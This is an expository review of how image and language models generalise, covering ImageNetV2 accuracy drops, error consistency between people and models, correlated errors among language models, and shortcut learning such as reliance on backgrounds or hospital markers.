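Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a less visible change than new cameras or odd settings in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions.

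Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would be expected to score 68.6% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in scores. The first was chance, but with 10,000 images it could account for only about one point in either direction. The second was that developers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test set, which would break the condition that a model is final before anyone sees its results. The newest models should then have lost the most, but the slope of 1.11 means that the models with the highest original scores lost slightly less. The remaining explanation was that the two sets of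 images differed. When the team built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores returned almost exactly to the original level.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this difference to how people had chosen the images. An image can be scored by the share of crowd workers who agree that it shows the intended class. With only a few workers per image, some unclear pictures score high by luck, so a set of images chosen for high scores is less clear than the scores suggest. After measuring again and correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 (±1.5) percentage points of an average drop of 11.7 points.

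### People on the old and new images

If the new images are harder to recognise, we might expect people to do worse on them too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five people on 1,000 images from each set, mixed together in random order. They had practised on other ImageNet images, and during the test they could consult a written guide and 100 example pictures per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. Since many photographs show several things, the researchers accepted any answer that correctly named something in the picture.

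| | Original images (%) | New images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The models Shankar and colleagues tested lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, while none of the five people's scores changed by more than one point. Training on about a thousand times as much data did not close this gap. The best model scored about as well as the people on the original images but worse than all five on the new ones.

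All five had co-written the paper, and three of them had reviewed the test images and labels months earlier. But memory probably doesn't explain the result, because the two who had never seen the images were just as steady. The result is also compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding, since an image can be unclear enough to deter a hurried crowd worker but still recognisable to a trained person who spends 26 seconds on it.

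People and models also had trouble with different images. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup or a nail. Only two images were in both groups. On inanimate objects, the people scored between 96.7% and 99.8%, while the best model scored 95.0% on the original images and 89.1% on the new ones.

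### Where newer models stand

Recent image networks have reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 but not removed it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for several large networks trained on huge image collections, each with a simple classifier added on top and trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 scored 88.4% on the original images and 81.4% on the new ones. PEcore and SigLIP 2 scored 89.3% and 89.1% on the original images, and both scored 81.6% on the new ones. These drops of 7 to 8 points are about three points smaller than the line from 2019 would predict. The networks' scores count only the one recorded label as correct, so they are not directly comparable with the human scores.

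Scores on ObjectNet have improved much more. DINOv3 scored 79.0% and PEcore 80.2%, compared with about 26% for the ResNet-50 copies in 2020, though the testing procedures may differ in detail. Broader training data probably explains part of this improvement. If the training data includes chairs lying on their sides, a picture of one is no longer outside the training distribution.

The original ImageNet test can no longer distinguish between the best models. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3% for this way of testing, but *DINOv3* had already reported the same score for PEcore. A higher score might also only mean that a model matches more of the wrong labels described earlier.

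ImageNetV2 has wrong labels too, but it is hard to know how many. Volkov and colleagues counted how often the label differed from the models' answer when GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 agreed. They estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. This assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new images as on the old ones, which is what ImageNetV2 was built to test, so the estimate can't be used to work out how much of the remaining drop comes from bad labels.

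General-purpose language models that accept images still trail specialised classifiers on ImageNet, but the gap shrinks when the labels are corrected. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images in 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 on the original labels and 7.7 points behind on the corrected ones.

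Language models' accuracy may also fall less when the style of the images changes. Volkov and colleagues measured accuracy on all images that have a single valid label, and on the 410 of them that show a toy, a drawing or some other imitation of the object. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, was 88.8% on the full set and 79.0% on the imitations, while GPT-5.4's was 77.9% and 75.6%. Hoeffding's margin for 410 images is 6.7 points, so the classifier's drop is very likely real, while GPT-5.4's could be due to chance.

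## Measuring whether models and people fail on the same cases

Similar accuracy, such as that of Esteva and colleagues' skin lesion network and the dermatologists, doesn't show how many errors the model and the people share. Researchers have to give both the same cases and compare the results case by case to measure this overlap. Shankar and colleagues did a rough version of this when they counted the ImageNet images that all five people or all 72 models got wrong. A measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa), quantifies the overlap for any pair of participants, human or model.

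### How error consistency works

The observed agreement between two decision makers is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. It is hard to interpret by itself, because accurate decision makers often agree by chance. Two people who are each right on 95% of cases will agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make a mistake on the same case.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this by working out how often two independent decision makers with the same accuracies would agree. Independent means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

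expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement above this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same cases. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative κ means they overlap less. The formula comes from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that measures how much two raters agree in their answers. Here it measures how much the two agree in which cases they get right and wrong.

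Suppose a person and a network classify the same 160 images. The person is right on 75% of them and the network on 54%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52, or about 83 images. If they are both right or both wrong on 99 images, the observed agreement is 0.619 and κ is (0.619 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.21. They agree on about 16 more images than expected by chance, out of a possible 77.

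When two decision makers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of cases on which the second copies the first's outcome, assuming its outcomes on the rest are independent. If c is the copied share and e is the expected agreement, they agree on all the copied cases and on a share e of the others, so the observed agreement is c + (1 − c)e. Subtracting e leaves c(1 − e), and dividing by 1 − e gives κ = c. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove this and extend it to unequal accuracies, where κ is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch in accuracy. In the example above, a κ of 0.21 corresponds to a network that copies about 26% of the person's outcomes.

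A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. In the example, one of the person and the network must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of the images, so their agreement cannot exceed 0.79 and κ cannot exceed 0.56. If one decision maker were right on 80% of cases and the other on 20%, the highest possible κ would be 0.12.

The lesion network is wrong on 446 lesions in a thousand. If κ between the network and a dermatologist were 0, the dermatologist would also be wrong on about 204 of those, or 46%. If κ were 0.3, the dermatologist would also be wrong on about 279 of them, or 63%.

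### Networks and people on altered photographs

On ordinary photographs, people and networks both chose the right broad category about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore concentrated on altered images that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and then the person chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each broad category, for example all the dog breeds.

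The altered images were 160 photographs that an edge detector had turned into something like line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

The researchers compared the people with sixteen standard networks. People agreed with each other well above chance about which images were hard, and pairs of networks agreed even more than pairs of people did on all three kinds of image. Between people and networks, κ was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings, and it was no higher for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks had a higher κ with people.

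On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. κ between two networks could be very high even when their designs differed. The highest value, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18.

The team also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system that led a benchmark for resemblance to the brain. Its κ with people on the cue-conflict images was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Although CORnet-S scored well at predicting the activity of neurons, its errors were evidently not human-like.

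### Larger models and generative models

All of these networks had trained on ImageNet. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested a wider range of 52 models, some trained on up to a billion images. They also collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise.

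The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but they still failed on different images than people did. In many cases, agreement with people, measured by κ, rose when a model had ten to a thousand times more training data. Most models still made the same errors as each other, even when one had trained on labels and another by a self-supervised method. Changing the training objective alone therefore did not make the errors more varied or more like those of people.

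Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used models that generate pictures from text to recognise objects. With Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to the test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, using a prompt such as "a bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original image as the model's answer. With the third model, Parti, they took the category under which the image was most probable.

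The team used the same 17 sets and the same human answers. Some of their results, averaged over all the sets, were:

| Model | How it classifies | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generates images | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CLIP, with 80 prompts | Matches images with text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generates images | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | Ordinary classifier, trained on 4 billion images | 0.80 | 0.26 |
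| Parti | Generates images | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-L | Ordinary classifier | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classifier | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Imagen made the most human-like errors, although it was not trained as a classifier. ViT-22B was more accurate but had a lower κ. ViT-L was far more accurate than ResNet-50, yet both had the same κ with people. Accuracy and human-like errors are therefore at least partly independent. Even Imagen agreed with people much less than two people agreed with each other.

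### Matching images by how hard people find them

An average over 17 sets mixes slightly blurred pictures with pictures that nobody can recognise. When everyone is guessing, κ is close to zero for any pair, so including such images can make models and people look less alike than they are. Grouping images by distortion strength does not help much, because a given step of blurring may not be as hard for people as the same step of added noise.

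Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 human answers in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and scored each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They converted each accuracy p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then subtracted the average log-odds for undistorted images from the average for distorted images, and divided the result by the standard deviation for undistorted images. Two distortions that look nothing alike can get the same score if they are equally hard for people.

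The 65 distortion conditions and the undistorted images fell into four groups, which could be called easy, moderate, severe and unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues left the unrecognisable images out of the comparison with models because human accuracy on them was at chance. They added a second measure, how often two decision makers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. To rank the models, they averaged the two measures and divided the result by the corresponding value for pairs of people.

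Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, most consistently made errors like people's. The ranking of the other models depended on how distorted the images were. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, failed more like people than vision transformers did. Transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other, were often more accurate than convolutional networks on easy images. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more like people's, about as similar as those of the vision-language models, while the convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred or noisy images.

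No model approached the agreement between two people in either group. The study's vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much older than the general-purpose models of 2026, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

The second measure detected differences that κ cannot, because κ treats failures on the same image as shared errors even when the wrong answers differ. When the researchers strongly reduced image contrast, people largely failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. With some other distortions, several people gave the same wrong answer, and models sometimes gave it too.

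### How solid the gap is

A κ from a few hundred images is imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recalculating κ each time. In simulations with 400 images, the 95% interval for a single pair was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference the 2021 study found between human–human and human–model pairs. They recommend at least 1,000 images for each decision maker.

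Averages over many people and conditions are steadier. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 results, people still agreed with each other more than with any model. The order of the models was much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, the benchmark that CORnet-S had led, any of the top ten models for κ could have ranked second. Small differences between models, such as the 0.02 between ViT-22B and CLIP in the table above, are therefore weak evidence about which model fails more like a person.

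Unequal accuracy is harder to deal with, and more images do not solve it. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so κ between them can be high. When a person is compared with a weak network, the difference in accuracy may limit κ to a low value, whichever images each gets wrong. This probably explains part of the gap in the 2020 study. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap remains for models that match human accuracy overall, although these models can still be far more accurate than people on one kind of distortion and far less on another. Klein and colleagues suggest using images that people get right half the time. On such images, κ equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy, so a model does not look less human merely because it makes fewer mistakes.

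The psychologist Chaz Firestone raised a more general problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A person who cannot name an object after a glimpse may still know what such objects look like. A network can likewise fail because of the resolution of its input or the list of answers it has to choose from. Firestone argued that a difference in behaviour shows a difference in ability only if both sides face similar constraints.

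The experiments above tried to equalise the constraints. In the 2021 study, participants saw images at the networks' input size, and a patterned mask followed each image after 200 milliseconds. The mask limits further processing in the brain, for which most of the networks have no equivalent. This makes the comparison fairer to the networks, but it records the errors people make after only a brief glimpse. For *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images, 19 students had 2.5 seconds to view each image and a cash bonus for doing well. Shankar and colleagues' participants took a median of 26 seconds. A person who has time to study a picture will fail on fewer images, and possibly on different ones, so a κ from brief glimpses does not directly measure how far a model's errors overlap with those of a careful checker.

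Hurried people also make random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong category, which lowers κ even between people who see the same way. On the cue-conflict images, κ between two people is 0.331, far below 1, although their visual systems are presumably much alike. A model's κ with people should therefore be judged against the human–human κ for the same images.

### Language models that share errors

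Most of this research on language models compares the models with each other. For this purpose, κ has the drawbacks that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the probabilities a model gives to each option. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) replaced the observed agreement with the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. They changed the expected agreement to match. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 for the right answer plus 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 for the wrong ones, or about 0.41, compared with 0.52 for ordinary κ.

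Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Errors were more similar among more accurate models on both sets of difficult questions the team used. This correlation across existing models does not identify a cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. In the HELM data set, which has 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random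 picks.

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate pairs also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

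However, people may also share more errors than random picking would produce. Multiple-choice questions often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and two people who don't know the answer may both choose it. The figures show that the models' errors are far from random, but we would need human answers to the same questions to tell whether models share more errors than people do.

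Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

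Spiro concluded that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, and contrasted the correlations with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But these are ordinary correlations, not κ, and Spiro's definition of error inflates them. Both models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose two forecasters answer questions with unrelated random numbers that have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the outcomes are yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. This is higher than any of Spiro's three values, which range from 0.74 to 0.82. The baseline would be different for good forecasters, because their forecasts partly follow the outcomes, but Spiro's correlations are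 still not enough to show that the models share a bias.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. For questions resolved afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Each figure rests on only five topics, and Spiro treats them as suggestive. The first could reflect models learning common human misjudgements from what people write, but it could easily be chance.

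### Whether difficulty explains the overlap

The formula for expected agreement treats every case as equally hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Their observed agreement is 0.82 on the easy questions and 0.58 on the hard ones, or 0.70 overall. Both have an overall accuracy of 60%, so the expected agreement is 0.52 and κ is 0.375. κ is above zero here only because the same questions are hard for both models.

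Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters for language models. ("Monoculture" means models agreeing more than they should.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the probability of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated both from the data, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and checked whether the remainders were correlated across models. If two models fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict, their remainders are positively correlated.

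On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared when the researchers accounted for difficulty, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face data, where the models formed two clusters. These clusters matched who had built the models and what they were built from, rather than any particular skill such as mathematics. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of real monoculture among those models.

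The result on HELM has another possible explanation, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models themselves. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it will simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the estimates of difficulty changed and the OpenAI models began to look alike. Similarly, 40 random forests, a standard kind of prediction program, were used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and their similarity became visible only after the researchers added other kinds of program. Jo and colleagues could not say which explanation is right for HELM.

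Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of ability and difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. No statistical test can therefore determine which baseline is correct, so researchers have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as unremarkable. They recommend reporting results under several reasonable baselines and with a varied set of models.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important reason for the trend they had reported. They examined whether excess agreement grows with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues examined how much there is overall, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. The trend could be real even if ordinary baselines exaggerate the overall level. Much of Goel and colleagues' data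 also came from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where some excess agreement remained after the correction.

The same objection applies to κ between people and image models. A positive value may only mean that both do worse on blurry pictures. Agreement between two people could also arise because some images are harder for everyone. But difficulty cannot explain why people agree with each other so much more than with models, because images that were equally hard for people and models would raise κ for both kinds of pair. Apart from the effect of unequal accuracy, a κ near zero between people and networks means that the images hard for people are not the ones hard for networks.

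Adding people's answers to the data would also help with the problem on HELM. A question that every model gets wrong looks hard if only models have tried it. If most people answer it correctly, the models probably share a weakness.

Whether to remove the effect of difficulty depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who suspects that two models learned the same flaw from the same training data should remove it. But when a doctor checks a model's diagnoses, a tumour they both miss goes undetected whether the cause is a shared flaw or a faint image, so the uncorrected overlap matters. Wrong labels distort κ for either purpose, because two decision makers who both correctly recognise a mislabelled picture are both counted as wrong. This could account for much of the overlap between models on ordinary ImageNet pictures, since many of the shared failures in Guo's study had wrong labels.

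### Same errors, different methods

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann intended κ to test whether two decision makers use the same strategy, and regarded similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for this. They gave the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same output, so comparing their results cannot tell them apart.

Convolutional networks may be an example of this in vision. Their errors were fairly close to human ones when images were moderately distorted, but the similarity largely disappeared under severe distortion. Xu and colleagues suggest that the similarity under moderate distortion could arise even if the networks relied mainly on texture and people on shape. In most photographs both cues lead to the same answer, since something shaped like a cat usually also has fur.

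## How models learn cues that people would not use

Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can classify them well by recognising the grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule like this a shortcut. It works on new cases that resemble the training data but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would still work. Researchers also use the word for the cue itself, which here is the grass.

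The same paper describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to classify by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, because the moons were smaller than the stars. As with the underspecified models described earlier, an ordinary held-out test could not have shown whether the network used position, pixel count or shape.

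### One training step with two cues

Suppose a logistic model has to tell waterbirds (label 1) from landbirds (label 0) using two numbers for each photograph. The first number describes the bird's shape and is 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird. The second describes the background and is 3 for water and −3 for land. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of photographs. Its number is larger in magnitude because the background fills more of the picture.

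Both weights start at zero, so every prediction is 0.5. The gradient is (prediction − label) × input, as before. For the shape weight, this is −0.5 in every photograph: (0.5 − 1) × 1 for a waterbird and (0.5 − 0) × (−1) for a landbird. For the background weight, it is −1.5 when the background matches the label and +1.5 when it does not, so the average is

0.95 × (−1.5) + 0.05 × 1.5 = −1.35

One step of size 1 over the whole training set therefore changes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1.35).

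| After one step | Background matches (95%) | Background does not match (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score in favour of the correct label | 0.5 + 4.05 = 4.55 | 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.990 | 0.028 |
| Loss | 0.011 | 3.58 |

The model is now right on the 95% and wrong on the other 5%. Its average loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.189. The size of the gradient on the shape weight has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.06, although shape is as reliable as before. An example contributes a large gradient only while the model's prediction for it is poor, and the model already gets most predictions nearly right by using the background.

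About five-sixths of the remaining gradient on shape comes from the exceptions, the 5% of photographs with the wrong background. These photographs also reduce the background weight, so if training continues with steps of the same size, this simple model classifies every photograph correctly after 23 steps in total. The weights on shape and background are then about 1.87 and 0.613, and the background contributes slightly less to the score (3 × 0.613 = 1.84) than shape does.

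### How memorising the exceptions prevents recovery

A larger model can lower the loss on the exceptions in another way. Suppose each photograph contains an accidental detail found in no other, such as a particular arrangement of twigs, and the model has a weight for each detail. If these weights add 8 to the score of each exception, that score rises from −3.55 to 4.45 and the loss on the exceptions falls almost to zero.

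The model now fits the whole training set with the shape and background weights still at 0.5 and 1.35. The gradient on shape has fallen again, from 0.06 to about 0.01, and training no longer lowers the background weight. But a new photograph of a waterbird on land has different twigs from those in the training photographs, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 2.8%.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on data where a shortcut was right in 90% of examples and easier to learn than the true cue. Without random noise in the examples, the model first relied on the shortcut and then moved to the true cue. When each example had its own noise, the model used the noise to fit the examples where the shortcut was wrong, and it kept failing on new examples of that kind. They also proved that, under certain conditions, such a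 model's predictions on new cases follow the shortcut almost every time. A shortcut may therefore do little lasting harm unless the model can also memorise the cases that contradict it.

### Cues that are easy to learn

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this loss of gradient on a second cue. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a more exact definition, in which one cue starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy when two cues differ in strength and overlap across the examples.

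Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each game. A network could fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They argue that learning to follow the arrows is a problem only because it leaves the network almost no gradient from which to learn chess. This gradient starvation can also be useful, because a network that ignores weak cues is less likely to fit noise.

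In one experiment, a network had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network's accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test. Gradient starvation, in which learning one cue slows the learning of others, is only part of the explanation. A quarter of the images were deliberately mislabelled, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour was therefore the better cue in the training data, and a method that only lowers the training loss favours it.

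Networks can also ignore a cue that predicts the training labels better than the one they use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a cue simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces can separate the classes with it. In one of their data sets, a simple cue was right in 95% of cases and several complex cues were always right. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and scored 100% on the test, but networks trained with it relied on it alone and scored about 95%. Some of the latter still fitted 99.9% of the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of those that the simple cue got wrong.

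Another of their data sets joined two small pictures into one image. A handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly. Replacing the vehicles at random did not affect their answers, but their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were replaced. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

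Researchers used artificial data for these tests because it is hard to define a single "feature" in ordinary photographs, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. The tests show how extreme the preference for simple cues can be, but not how often it is that extreme in practice.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue that the word "strength" tends to mix together. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Availability depends on factors such as the cue's size, how often it is repeated in the input and how much processing it needs. In the worked example, the background is less predictive than shape but three times as available.

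Hermann and colleagues generated data with two imperfect cues and compared each network with the best possible classifier. This is a fairer standard than expecting a network to ignore the weaker cue, because using both cues can give more accurate predictions. Deep networks relied on the more available cue more than the best classifier did, and adding layers increased this bias. When that cue was available enough, they preferred it even if the other cue was more predictive. Linear models had little of this bias, but one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. This is compatible with the failure of Bayat and colleagues' linear model, because Hermann and colleagues' data contained only the two cues and no accidental details to memorise.

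In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A standard network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks so often rely on them.

### Birds, pneumonia and COVID-19

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with Waterbirds, a collection of images that combine photographs of birds with land or water scenes. Most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its landbirds on land. Researchers report a model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies least accurately. In Bayat and colleagues'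 comparison, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%.

Hermann and colleagues varied how often the background matched the bird while keeping the bird 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in unusual settings fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when the team enlarged the birds, removed parts of the background or removed its colour.

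Shortcuts in medical data sets may be hard to notice. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues report that it did well on new X-rays from the same hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the network could predict it reasonably well without learning much about the disease.

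A made-up example shows how well such a network could appear to perform. Suppose 30% of 1,000 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, compared with 2% of 1,000 patients at another. A program assigns every patient their hospital's rate, using no information about their lungs. If we randomly pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from both hospitals combined, the program gives the ill patient the higher probability about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it does no better than chance.

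Some networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays have similarly relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down (Roberts et al., 2021, cited in Bayat et al.). Posture probably predicts the disease in such data because very ill patients often cannot stand for an X-ray. A network that relies on posture could miss mild COVID-19 in a patient who can stand, or wrongly detect the disease in a patient who is lying down because of a broken hip.

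### Whether networks rely on texture

The best-known evidence that human and machine vision differ comes from the cue-conflict images described earlier, which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used in their study. When an image combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant", while people tended to answer "cat". The researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture and people towards shape.

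Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They argue that testing a network on images with conflicting cues does not show how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures. They also found three flaws in the images and the procedure. The texture often included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape appeared in only one place. People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

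Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that independently supports the objection about the background. Tartaglini and colleagues gradually faded the texture around the object, and networks chose the shape more often as the texture faded.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They used 800 images in 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and answered by pressing buttons labelled with words. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original images people and networks kept.

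| Accuracy kept (%) | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

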